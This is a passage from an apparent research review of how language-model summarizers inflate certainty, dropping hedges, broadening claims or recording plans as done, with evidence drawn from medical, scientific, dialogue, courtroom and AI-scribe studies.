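Plain negations, such as "no pneumonia", cause a larger problem. They make up 3,233 of the 9,184 pairs, or 35%, but express no doubt. A model that turned "no pneumonia" into "pneumonia" would be contradicting the source, which is a different error from dropping a hedge and probably much rarer. But "The scan did not show pneumonia" contains the word "pneumonia" and none of the listed negative cues, so a simple search could record it as a definite assertion.

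The possible effect on the results is large. Gemini's handoff summaries kept the level in 46% of retained targets and asserted 38% as definite. Suppose that 35% of those retained targets were negations, as in the benchmark as a whole:

- If the benchmark correctly counted every negation as kept, only about 16% of the hedged targets kept their level, and as many as 59% became definite.
- If it wrongly counted every negation as an assertion, about 70% of the hedged targets kept their level, and only about 5% became definite.

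Both extremes are unlikely, and the range would be narrower if the summaries left out more negative findings than other findings, as summaries tend to do. But the published totals don't show where in this range the true rate lies. Separate results for each level would help a lot.

A smaller concern is that the four outcomes should cover every retained target but add up to only 84–93%, and the paper doesn't account for the rest. Another is that two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 extracted pairs and judged 82% correct on average. The benchmark gives good reason to think that models state tentative diagnoses as fact, but its most quotable result, that they preserve uncertainty less than half the time, is less certain.

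### Why the medical results differ so much

Besides single sentences, Belem and colleagues tested whole documents, using 500 scientific abstracts and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched the claims or sentences in the two versions before comparing their certainty. It found that certainty changed in 15–25% of claims from the abstracts, usually increasing, but in only 2–5% of sentences from the X-ray reports.

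Both medical studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5, so a difference between models can't explain the gap in their results. Belem and colleagues found that the model made about 3% of the sentences in X-ray reports firmer, while Du and colleagues found that it turned 42–45% of retained targets into definite assertions.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Every X-ray report had at least one uncertain sentence, but most sentences were plain descriptions that expressed little doubt. Du and colleagues counted only statements with a cue. The X-ray reports in the single-sentence test averaged about six sentences each. If the full reports were of similar length, an inflation rate of 3% would mean roughly one firmer sentence in every six reports. If each report also had just one hedged sentence, the model would have inflated about 18% of the hedged sentences. In the single-sentence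 test, models made 25–30% of the least certain X-ray sentences firmer, which is even closer to Du and colleagues' result.

The tasks also differed. Belem and colleagues asked for a paraphrase with no more sentences than the original, or for a numbered list of the findings in their original order. Du and colleagues asked for a concise handoff or a plain-language rewrite of documents averaging 572 words, and neither instruction required the model to cover the findings one by one. A handoff summary leaves much more room for a model to drop a qualifying phrase.

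The scoring rules also widened the gap between the results. The judge could accept "might have" as a fair replacement for "possibly", and it counted a pair as unchanged when its two answers conflicted. A search for fixed cues may instead overlook an unfamiliar hedge and count the text as unhedged. Nobody has validated the whole-document version of the judge against independent human ratings, so it may miss changes in longer texts.

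For a police force or hospital choosing a summarizer, the share of hedged claims that become firm is more useful than the overall rate. An overall rate of 3% could still mean that most of the hedged claims became firm. Neither team ran its measure on the other's outputs, although doing so would show how much of their disagreement comes from the scoring.

### Broader claims with the hedges still in place

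A summary can also go beyond its source without becoming more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models and looked for claims that were broader than those in the original papers. They counted three kinds of change:

- A result about particular people becomes a statement about a whole group.
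- A result in the past tense becomes one in the present tense.
- A description of what happened becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported that in a trial of hip and knee surgery, patients had more blood clots with aspirin than with enoxaparin. Llama wrote that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" in preventing clots after these operations. The word "suggests" sounds cautious, but the sentence turns a result from one trial into a general claim about how effective the drugs are. A test that looked only for lost hedges might score it as an improvement.

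Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of Llama 3.3's. Claude models were an exception, with no significant difference from the originals. Most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones, but even the newer ones date from March 2025 or earlier.

The study also compared the models' summaries with ones experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarizes medical research for doctors. The experts had covered the same 100 full-length articles as some of the models, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that these experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and that a university press office might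 have done worse.

The same kind of change could do harm in a case record. If a mother says "He shouted at me on Friday" and the summary reads "He shouts at her", one incident has become a habit, even though no hedge was removed. Neither of the certainty measures described above would be good at catching this.

### Telling the model to keep the doubt

The easiest remedy is to put an instruction in the prompt. Du and colleagues added several, including "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements." With these instructions, the models kept the level of certainty in 56–63% of retained targets in handoff summaries and 43–48% in patient versions. Every model improved on both tasks, by 7 to 19 percentage points. The models also mentioned more of the conditions.

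The new instructions also told the models to stay as close as possible to the original meaning and level of detail. This probably made the output more similar to the source overall, so the improvement can't be credited to the sentence about hedges alone. If the models copied more of the original phrases, a search for fixed cues would also have matched more of them.

Using the scientific sentences, Belem and colleagues added their instructions one at a time. They first told the models to preserve the meaning, then not to hallucinate, and finally to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, the average distortion rate fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news.

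Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the models' tendency to make claims firmer. With that instruction, they strengthened and weakened sentences about equally often, but about 40% of rewrites still had the wrong level of certainty. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out in a court file, because making one witness's guess sound firm doesn't correct the record of another witness whose firm identification now sounds tentative.

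Asking for accuracy in general can backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. DeepSeek went from 46 broad conclusions in 100 medical summaries to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 31 to 24. The researchers compare this to people who can't stop thinking of something after being told not to, but they haven't tested the idea. A prompt that names the specific error seems a better choice than one that asks for accuracy, though none of these results would justify relying on the prompt alone. (Remedies that check the finished text against its source are a separate matter.)

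### Why models lean towards certainty

Shortening a text leaves less room for hedges, but a rewrite can also make a claim firmer without saving any words, for example by changing "suggest" to "prove". Belem and colleagues found that rewrites were more likely to be firmer when they were shorter than the source. News rewriting still increased inflation after the researchers controlled for length and similarity of meaning. Even among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models made about half firmer.

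Distortion rates rose by 9% to 20% under greedy decoding, in which a model always takes the most probable next word instead of choosing partly by chance. Most of the extra changes were upward. If random choices were causing the distortion, greedy decoding should have reduced it, so the effect is not just random variation in wording.

Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 55% and "may be" 45%. If it samples from these probabilities, it will write "may be" almost half the time. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, it will write "is" every time, even though "is" is only slightly more probable.

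Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite for broad conclusions. The odds of one were 76% lower at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness, than at 0.7, so they recommend the lower setting. The two studies tested different models and different kinds of error, so both results may be right. But a developer who lowers the temperature to prevent one kind of error could be making the other worse.

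Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and how strongly. The answers had almost no relationship with how the models changed the claims' certainty (a correlation of about −0.1). A model's answer to a direct question may not capture everything it has learned about a subject, but this is still decent evidence against the idea that models strengthen the claims they already support. It also suggests that a model could strengthen a claim on which it has no position, such as who took a set of car keys.

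A lack of understanding doesn't fully explain these errors either. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts, each with one target, and asked it to find the cue and name the level. It was right 78% of the time. It was very good at recognising absent conditions and weakest on "possible", the level between "probable" and "indeterminate". In its own handoff summaries, the model had preserved the level for only 46% of the targets it kept.

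Du and colleagues conclude that the model can recognise uncertainty but doesn't prioritise preserving it. That is plausible, but the comparison between labelling and summarising isn't quite fair. The labelling task defined the levels and drew attention to a single condition, and the summaries may have scored badly partly because of how the benchmark handles reworded hedges. Gemini also made mistakes on about a fifth of the extracts, so some uncertainty may be lost because the model misreads it.

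Models probably change the certainty of findings partly because of habits learned from particular kinds of writing. When asked for news, Claude and Gemini used the phrases of science journalism, such as "Researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' own "We find" and changed the certainty less. But using the same judge, Belem and colleagues found a change in certainty in 44–75% of the models' news versions, compared with 24% of the human-written news versions of the same findings. This comparison is rough because the journalists had different instructions and more context. Journalistic habits also can't explain why models distort findings when asked only for a plain paraphrase.

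*SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after language models became widespread, shows that common hedging words fell by 23% in abstracts. This may be because researchers use models that remove hedges, or because the researchers themselves now write differently.

The remaining explanation is that developers train models to sound decisive. Most models get further training from human ratings, and people may rate confident answers more highly. Belem and colleagues cite research by Zhou and others, which found that models came to favour expressions of certainty after this kind of training and that human raters penalized expressions of doubt. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite similar 2025 findings that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

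This explanation may well be right, but for rewriting it is still conjecture. Zhou's experiments tested question answering, where the model has to decide how confident to sound. In a rewrite, the source text already determines how confident the model should sound. A good test would be to give the same hedged sentences to versions of one model from before and after the further training, but none of these studies did that.

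### From written hedges to spoken ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from carefully written sources. A radiologist who types "possible pneumonia" has chosen a standard hedge and put it right next to the condition. Scientists usually revise their sentences several times before publication. Witnesses have no such chance, and may express doubt with a trailing "maybe" or a correction halfway through a sentence.

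The closest evidence on speech comes from *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, which studied Japanese YouTube videos. The number of conversational hedges its summaries lost depended on the method used to shorten the transcripts. The study measured how often hedges occurred in the whole text, so it can't show which claims became firmer. Its speakers were also making videos for an audience, which is very different from answering a police officer's questions.

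None of the controlled tests included an inaudible word, a "yeah" from an unknown speaker or an accusation that the witness takes back. A model can preserve the doubt in "possible pneumonia" by keeping one adjective, but to preserve it in the missing-car witness's answer, the model would have to work out which words she had taken back and notice that the transcript was incomplete. The error rates for clinical notes and scientific papers could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for testimony like hers.

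## Studies of summaries made from conversation

In conversation, a claim and the doubt about it can be ten minutes apart or come from different people, and sometimes the doubt isn't in the words at all. These constructed examples show what can go wrong:

- A claim can build up over several turns. A witness says she got home at six, and later mentions that she had missed her usual bus, "so it might have been after that". A summarizer that relies on her first answer will write "She got home at 6 p.m."
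- An answer may mean nothing without its question. "Twice" refers to threats if the officer asked how often the man said he would hit her, and to assaults if the officer asked how often he did.
- "Yeah" can mean "I agree" or only "I'm listening". A mother who says "yeah" while a social worker recounts a neighbour's complaint hasn't necessarily accepted that the complaint is true.
- Speakers correct themselves. "I gave her two tablets, well, I put two out and she had one" begins with a false statement that looks perfectly good on its own.
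- Tone can carry the doubt. "It was Tuesday", in a rising voice, is a guess or a request for confirmation, but without a question mark it reads as a plain statement.

Research on summarizing dialogue covers these problems unevenly. Much of it uses typed chats, which have no tone of voice and no overlapping speech.

### Sorting the errors

*CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes eight types of factual error in dialogue summaries, in an early attempt to classify them. A modality error gets a word like "may" or "should" wrong, so that "School may be cancelled today" becomes "School is cancelled today". A negation error wrongly adds or drops a "not". A tense error can present a future event as a past one, as when a summary says that children "went" to the library when they "will go".

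Volunteers, including some of the researchers, checked summaries of 100 typed chats and 20 four-person meetings. Three language models of the time (BART, Pegasus and T5) had written them. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the three:

| Error | Chat summaries with the error | Meeting summaries with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 55–63% | 80–90% |
| Wrong person or pronoun | 25–46% | 35–50% |
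| Negation | 1–7% | 5–25% |
| Modality | 3–6% | 5–20% |
| Tense | 2–3% | 0–10% |

These models are obsolete, and with 20 meetings, each summary counts for 5%. The modality rates are also percentages of all summaries, not of tentative claims, so they may look low partly because some chats contained nothing tentative.

Tang and colleagues then retrained the models, partly by showing them corrupted summaries as examples of what to avoid. In summaries of the chats, two of the three retrained models made far fewer errors about who did what. Modality errors fell from 6% to 1% for BART but rose slightly for the other two, so better tracking of speakers evidently doesn't guarantee better handling of words like "may".

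The definitions in *CONFIT* compare each summary with a reference summary that a person wrote. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) objects that a reference can't represent the whole dialogue and may itself be wrong. One of the examples in *CONFIT* bears this out. Amanda says in a chat that she has just texted Larry, and the model's summary says she "will text" him. But the human reference says she "needs to contact" him, which also turns something she has done into something she has yet to do. (The volunteers did have the chat in front of them as well as the reference.)

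### Plausible things that nobody said

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) tested GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, on everyday dialogues. Two linguists marked each passage in the summaries that the dialogue contradicted or did not support. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such passage.

Roughly 38% of the two models' errors were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% of BART's. These inferences are like the "concern" that Haworth found in a police record although nobody had mentioned it. In one dialogue, Greg and Betsy argue about who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 calls him "their son", which is probably right, although neither of them says so.

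Ferracane and colleagues explain the gap with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Greg and Betsy know who Johnny is, so they don't say. To tell a complete story, a summarizer has to supply the relationship itself. Ferracane and colleagues consider this reasonable in casual conversation but more serious elsewhere, such as when a doctor and patient discuss blood sugar and the summary says that the patient has diabetes. In a social worker's file, whether Greg is the boy's father could be the question in dispute.

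Telling a summarizer to preserve hedges wouldn't prevent it from overstating certainty in this way, because nobody in the conversation used a hedge such as "Johnny may be our son".

Of the newer models' reference errors, 58% credited information or a statement to the wrong source, compared with 5% of BART's. The rest of BART's reference errors were mistakes about whom a pronoun or noun referred to.

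Automatic checkers did badly on these summaries. Ferracane and colleagues scored the checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on faulty summaries and on sound ones, so guessing gives about 50%. Four established checkers scored between 40% and 50%. The best new method, which prompted ChatGPT separately about each type of error, reached 70%. It included a second check meant to accept common-sense inferences, which suits family chats but could also approve "drove off" in the missing-car case.

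### Newer models, and models as checkers

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later work has found related problems. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 summarize 192 typed conversations between people and an AI assistant, and experienced annotators marked the errors. About 70% of the summaries had at least one error that the team classed as hallucination, which they defined broadly enough to include putting turns in the wrong order.

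Ramnath and colleagues found that 21% of the summaries stated a speaker's claim as fact, which they classify separately as "viewpoint distortion". This often happened at the start, where people had explained why they wanted help and the summary repeated the explanation as true. Similarly, an officer summarizing a witness statement might write "Danny took the keys" instead of "She said Danny took the keys". The witness may have been certain, but the recording supports only that she said it. Ramnath and colleagues accept the shorter form when little is at stake, but not when, for example, a customer is talking to a bank.

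Ramnath and colleagues' "changed meaning" category, which includes exaggerations and questions turned into statements, is the closest to certainty inflation. It was also the hardest for language models to detect. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 52%, both barely better than guessing. On viewpoint distortion they reached 78% and 57%. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models flag changes of meaning less readily than their annotators did, and they say that better prompts might have helped. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better, but a police force shouldn't assume that a second model will notice where the first one made a claim sound more certain.

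Breaking summarization into steps may reduce invented content. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o extracts facts from a meeting, scores them and plans the summary in separate stages. The median hallucination score, where lower is better, was 1 with separate stages, 2 when GPT-4o did everything at once, and 4.5 or 5 when the developers merged only two of the stages. If merging causes the errors, it is odd that merging two stages scored worse than merging all of them. The score also doesn't separate lost uncertainty from other invented content.

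*SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) examined how speech recognition errors affect summaries of real telephone calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian. GPT-4o summarized each call twice, once from an accurate English translation and once from a machine translation of an automatic transcript. With the software's errors, coverage of the important facts fell by nearly half, but more than 90% of the statements in the summaries were still judged to be supported by the accurate translation. Sung and colleagues found that the summaries had become more generic. This is a fairly safe kind of failure, since "they discussed a trip" gives the reader less information but not a wrong destination.

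However, the 90% depends on a checker that was far too lenient. Sung and colleagues tested it on statements that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a conversation. It accepted 92% of the supported statements but also 60% of the unsupported ones, at the setting they chose and with the whole conversation to search. Most of its mistakes involved changed tenses or swapped speakers. In one, a speaker remembered their mother "getting in trouble if" somebody was sick, and the checker accepted a statement that treated this as an actual event.

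People also find this hard. The labelled statements came from a 2009 dataset, and its annotators had all agreed on only half of the statements originally collected. Sung and colleagues also questioned some of the remaining labels, so the checker may be somewhat better than its results suggest. But a high faithfulness score from the checker is still weak evidence that a summary kept plans as plans and guesses as guesses.

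### Losing "kind of" and gaining "possibly"

The best evidence on hedges in speech is still *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, a September 2026 study of Japanese medical videos. The study used Qwen2-7B, a small 2024 model, to summarize 74 long videos, and counted Japanese hedges from two lists. The conversational list had the equivalents of "maybe", "kind of", "I feel that" and "I wonder", and the formal list had those of "probably", "possibility" and "it is considered that".

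Conversational hedges fell from more than 45 per thousand words in the transcripts to about nine in the summaries. Formal hedges rose to about five per thousand, and their share of all hedges rose from at most a tenth to more than a third.

Counting only formal hedges would make these summaries look more cautious than the speakers. Suppose a witness says "It was kind of a blue car, might have been a Ford", and the summary reads "The car was blue and was possibly a Ford." If "possibly" counts as a hedge but "kind of" and "might have been" do not, the speech has no hedges and the summary has one. The summary would then score as an improvement, even though it removed the witness's doubt about the colour.

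Rates per thousand words can also mislead in another way. If a 10,000-word transcript has 20 formal hedges and a 400-word summary has two, the rate rises from two per thousand words to five, even though 18 hedges are gone. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a summary leaves out most of the claims the hedges were attached to.

The drop in conversational hedges probably overstates the loss of doubt, because the Japanese word for "kind of" (*nanka*) is also a common filler. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine how each expression was used in context. Words expressing certainty also became less common in the summaries, so the researchers reject the simple explanation that summarizing made everything more assertive.

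Still, a second language model mistook 32 of the 64 misleading videos for reliable ones when given the summaries, but only one when given the full transcripts. The researchers suggest that summaries made rambling, emotional talk look more coherent and authoritative, but the experiment can't show how much the missing hedges contributed to the errors.

Selecting sentences without rewriting them preserves any hedges they contain, and it had no significant effect on the rate of either kind of hedge. But in a check of eight videos, this method found only 23% of the medically relevant sentences, so it can still lose qualifications in the sentences it skips.

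### Listening instead of reading

If transcripts lose tone, summarizing from the recording might solve the problem. Two studies have compared people who did this with people who worked from text.

In *Speech vs. Transcript*, Sharma, Shon and colleagues (2024) had professional summarizers work from two-minute extracts of 1,002 radio recordings. Their summaries averaged 57 words when they listened to the extracts and 79 when they read transcripts. The listeners picked out main points, while the readers included more names and details, probably because a page is easier to look back through than a recording.

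The evidence on accuracy conflicts. The listeners' summaries scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of consistency with the source, at 84.6 out of 100 compared with 82.7 for the readers' summaries. But in a smaller test, 15 human raters chose the readers' summary as more accurate in 40% of comparisons and the listeners' in 23%. The raters checked the summaries against the transcript, which puts listeners at a disadvantage. If a listener had correctly written that a guest sounded unsure, the raters would have found nothing in the transcript to support it.

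*Beyond Transcripts* (Chaparala, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of 13 telephone conversations made from audio with summaries made from accurate manual transcripts, so recognition errors couldn't affect the result. The audio-based summaries were about half as long and covered half as many key facts (19% compared with 38%). Coverage rose to 41% after another person edited each audio-based summary while listening to the same call.

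How much annotators revised their summaries depended heavily on whether they started with the audio or the transcript. Those who wrote from the audio and then read the transcript added almost as many words as their first draft contained. Those who wrote from the transcript and then listened to the call changed only about 1% of their text. Perhaps they heard nothing new, or perhaps they had already settled on an interpretation, which would resemble the priming in Fraser's experiments.

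Chaparala and colleagues also found that an automated judge gave lower consistency scores to summaries that people wrote from audio. They take this as a sign that the writers included information from the recording that wasn't in the transcript. If so, the summaries scored lower because their writers had used the recording.

Access to sound clearly changes how much people write and what they select, but neither study shows whether listening preserves a speaker's uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues note that their measures ignore emotion, emphasis and prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech), and Chaparala and colleagues say they have no way to check whether summaries represent prosody correctly. The effect on certainty is also unknown for the language model with audio input that Chaparala and colleagues tried.

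### Court examinations and cleaned interviews

Court transcripts are closer to the records this report covers than radio or family calls are. In 2023 Epps, Njoo and colleagues summarized 59 witness examinations from five US trials. Lawyers at the Innocence Project supplied the transcripts. They read thousands of pages in search of wrongful convictions, so reliable summaries would save them a lot of time.

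The team used a version of BART trained on news articles. Unlike news, the original transcripts label questions and answers "Q" and "A", so the researchers also tested versions with labels such as "The Witness" or phrases such as "The Witness says". Two non-lawyers judged each summary. Summaries of all the rewritten formats were significantly more factual than summaries of the original format, although errors remained in every condition.

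Some errors were absurd, such as a summary saying that a witness had "never seen a dog in his life" when he had answered questions about people nicknamed "Rock" and "Blue Dog". Epps and colleagues worry more about subtle errors, because readers are less likely to notice them. But their scoring couldn't distinguish subtle errors from obvious ones. A summary counted as unfactual if it got a single name, pronoun or statement wrong, and there was no category for a lost "I think".

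BART could read only about 1,024 tokens at a time, so Epps and colleagues split longer examinations, summarized the parts and joined the results. If a witness withdrew an answer several pages later, the answer and the withdrawal could easily end up in different parts. Current models can read a whole examination at once, but they may still fail to connect the two. The study's results are therefore best read as an early demonstration that a transcript's format matters, and they are a poor guide to today's error rates.

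*Preserving Pragmatic Integrity* proposes a benchmark that would more directly test the effect of tidying transcripts. It would compare original and cleaned transcripts from *Roda Viva*, a Brazilian television interview programme with more than 700 interviews of over an hour each. The hypothesis is that removing hesitations and reformulations makes language models more likely to turn uncertain statements into categorical ones. The published abstract includes no results.

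The planned measurements are calibration and semantic entropy, which is roughly how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Both concern the model's own confidence, so the benchmark would also need to compare what the guest said with what the model wrote.

### The missing experiment on overlap

Overlapping speech could make several of these errors more likely. *Balancing ASR and diarization in end-to-end LLMs for multi-talker speech recognition* (2026) describes a speech model that tended to fill overlapping speech with repeated listener responses such as "yes", even after its developers had removed such words from the training transcripts. The developers think the model could detect that people were talking at once but couldn't make out the words, so it produced what overlaps usually contain. The same error could add a "yeah" after "So he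 drove off?" in a transcript.

*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that some meeting summaries attribute statements to the wrong person because speech software merged speaking turns. It also notes that the summarizer may use context to complete a sentence.

The summarizer may have no sign that two people spoke at once. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two transcription competitions, examines how far meeting summaries depend on correct words and speaker labels. The researchers gave the summarizer the labels but left out the start and end times of each utterance, which they considered unnecessary for summarization. Without the times, a "yeah" spoken over a question looks the same as a "yeah" that answers it. The review also notes that a language model can compensate for some transcription errors, but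 in testimony the wording it supplies may be only a good guess at what the speaker said.

None of these studies measures how often a tentative or unclear statement becomes firm because people were talking at once. Researchers could measure this using telephone calls recorded with each speaker on a separate channel. They would mix the channels once with the overlap intact and once with one channel shifted slightly to remove it, then run both versions through the same recogniser and summarizer several times. The spoken words would be identical, so a consistent difference in how firmly the summaries state a claim would come from the timing. Summarizing an accurate transcript with the overlap marked would help show whether the recogniser or the summarizer was responsible.

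## Audits of medical scribes and of the clinicians who correct them

Because AI scribes already turn live conversations into official records, medicine has audits of commercial products and thousands of drafts corrected by professionals, both of which research on testimony lacks. But few of these audits set out to measure how often scribes turn ambiguous statements into confident ones, and most published error rates don't separate this failure from wrong doses, missing allergies and invented names.

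### Three products and 142 consultations

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, anonymized as A, B and C, and obtained 565 notes. Scribe A worked from transcripts and produced two notes per consultation in different formats, while Scribes B and C worked from replayed audio and each produced one.

None of the consultations involved a real patient. In 57 of them, clinicians in the UK talked to actors, and another 45 were simulated American appointments. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. The scripted consultations lowered the overall error rate despite these details. At least one failure turned up in 43% of the notes from the UK recordings, compared with 18% of the notes from the scripts with planted details.

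The search for errors had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript 12 times. In 11 passes it looked for one particular kind of error, and in the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The model rated the importance of each one, and Fox and colleagues dropped those it rated low. That left 5,898 candidates.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately tried to refute each candidate, with instructions to reject it if rejection was at all defensible.
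4. When the two disagreed, which happened 812 times, GPT-5.4 decided.

Only 618 candidates remained, from 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Several passes could find the same mistake, so the team estimates that they represent about 265 distinct errors.

Two clinicians then judged samples of the findings without knowing which had survived. Fox, a physician, accepted 20 of 21 surviving findings, and a clinician with no other role in the study accepted 12 of 12. These checks are weaker than they look, because the samples contained no deliberately false findings and the two clinicians together rejected only one of the 46 items they saw.

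In the rejected item, a note gave a reason and a time for a patient stopping a medication, but the transcript marked that part of the recording as uncertain. Fox decided that the transcript was too unclear to prove the note wrong. An audit like this will therefore tend to miss confident claims based on inaudible speech, since nobody can show what the speaker said.

The products also had no access to patient records, which many hospitals would supply. This matters because 93 of the findings were invented names or sexes. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Without those findings and another 44 about invented dates, the share of notes with a failure falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The share could differ at a hospital that connects its scribe to patient records, because the extra information could also prevent other errors or introduce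 new ones.

The team carried out the study at Composo, where Fox works, and the authors build commercial tools for evaluating AI, so they could benefit if hospitals conclude that scribes need more checking. They used none of their own products to find the errors, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings. But the vendors' terms kept them from publishing the notes, so outsiders can't fully recheck the results.

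### Which failures concern certainty

Many of the 618 findings have little to do with certainty. Scribe B halved a dose of paracetamol, and Scribe C replaced a patient's ibuprofen with a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Scribe A's omissions of the clinician's working diagnosis account for 53 findings.

Fox and colleagues sorted most of the findings into 17 groups. In six of them, the notes typically make something more definite than it was in the consultation:

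| In the consultation | In the note | Findings in the group | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception was to arrange an ECG (a heart tracing) | ECG performed | 32 | 11 |
| The clinician discussed a choice of two antibiotics | Both prescribed | 14 | 4 |
| The clinician proposed a thumb splint, then took it back | Splint applied | 11 | 1 |
| A telephone call, so no examination was possible | Examination findings | 42 | 10 |
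| The pain "started yesterday" | A specific calendar date | 44 | 17 |
| The problem began "last December" | December 2025 | 21 | 2 |

The first three groups are the clearest cases, because each changes an event's status. They make up 57 findings, or 9% of the total. All six groups make up 27%, but that includes dates, and a scribe given today's date can reasonably work out when "yesterday" was. Both percentages are shares of findings, not notes, and the counts include duplicates. For example, the 11 splint findings come from about two distinct errors.

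The splint case closely resembles the missing-car witness's "no, he was going to". The clinician suggested a thumb spica, a type of splint, and then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note had "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made a similar mistake. Mishearing can't explain Scribe A's version, because it worked from a transcript that included the retraction. Across the first three groups, 17 of the 57 findings came from Scribe A, so better speech recognition alone wouldn't prevent these errors.

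An instruction to preserve hedges would not stop a summarizer from recording a planned ECG as one already done, since the plan needn't contain a hedge. A doctor who later reads that the patient had an ECG may look for a result that doesn't exist or, worse, assume that somebody else has already seen it. Plans seem to be a weak point in summaries of written records too. Kornblith (2025) reports that when GPT models summarized emergency department visits, inaccuracies and inventions were most common in the plan section.

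The telephone consultations show how a patient's account can become a clinician's observation. In one, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. Scribe C still produced a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. The patient may have described the rash accurately, but the note implies that a professional saw it.

In the most alarming example, a clinician asked about allergies during a consultation about chest pain, and the patient's answer is inaudible on the recording. Scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. A later reader would have no reason to replay the recording.

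None of the 17 groups consists of tentative diagnoses that became firm, an error that Du and colleagues often found in summaries of written clinical documents. These scribes may seldom make that error, or the audit may have wrongly rejected cases of it. The instructions for refuting candidate errors allowed "justified clinical inference" as a reason to reject one, and a model could easily apply that reason to a note that turned "possibly pneumonia" into "pneumonia".

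### Why the same notes can have a rate of 28% or 97%

To find out how much the instructions mattered, Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. The original, strict instruction told it to reject a candidate whenever it was uncertain. The new, lenient one told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. They also looked up what each model had decided on its own in the original review:

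| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes and the candidate errors are the same in every row. A vendor could truthfully say that about a quarter of the notes had a serious problem, and a critic that nearly all of them needed correcting. Fox and colleagues don't claim that either figure is the true rate. Their clinicians seem closer to the lenient standard. They reviewed 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and called all of them genuine errors.

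Two of those 13 concern the same conversation about medication. The clinician speculated about what the patient was taking, the patient gave an ambiguous "yes", and two of the products each recorded this as a confirmed list of current medicines. Both strict reviewers had rejected these as errors, but the independent clinician accepted both and graded them critical, the most serious level.

Certainty errors are especially sensitive to how strictly reviewers judge them. The strict review upheld 32.2% of candidate errors involving wrong doses and measurements, but only 4.5% of those involving plans or possibilities written as done or definite, the lowest rate for any category. Under the lenient instruction, every category with enough candidates to measure reached at least 63%. A reviewer can check a dose by comparing two numbers, but has to judge how firm a claim should be. A strict audit will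 therefore make certainty inflation look rare compared with other errors, whether or not it is.

Error rates also depend on the unit being counted. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study from the scribe vendor Tortus AI that Fox and colleagues cite, found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in notes. If a note has 30 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, about 36% of notes will contain at least one, so this rate may be no better than one note in three. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they probably cluster in difficult consultations. A review, *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, quotes one study that found errors in 70% of drafts and another that found 26.3% of key clinical elements missing or wrong. These two figures also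 use different units, so they can't be ranked.

NHS England requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but Fox and colleagues report that no regulator they looked at has set a standard for calculating one. A hospital can therefore compare two products only by running them on the same consultations and having the same reviewers apply the same instructions.

### What clinicians change in the drafts

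Clinicians edit these drafts before signing them, so their edits might show where the drafts were too certain. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two commercial scribes with the final notes at University of California Health. The study covered 62,811 pairs of note sections, such as the patient's history or the assessment and plan.

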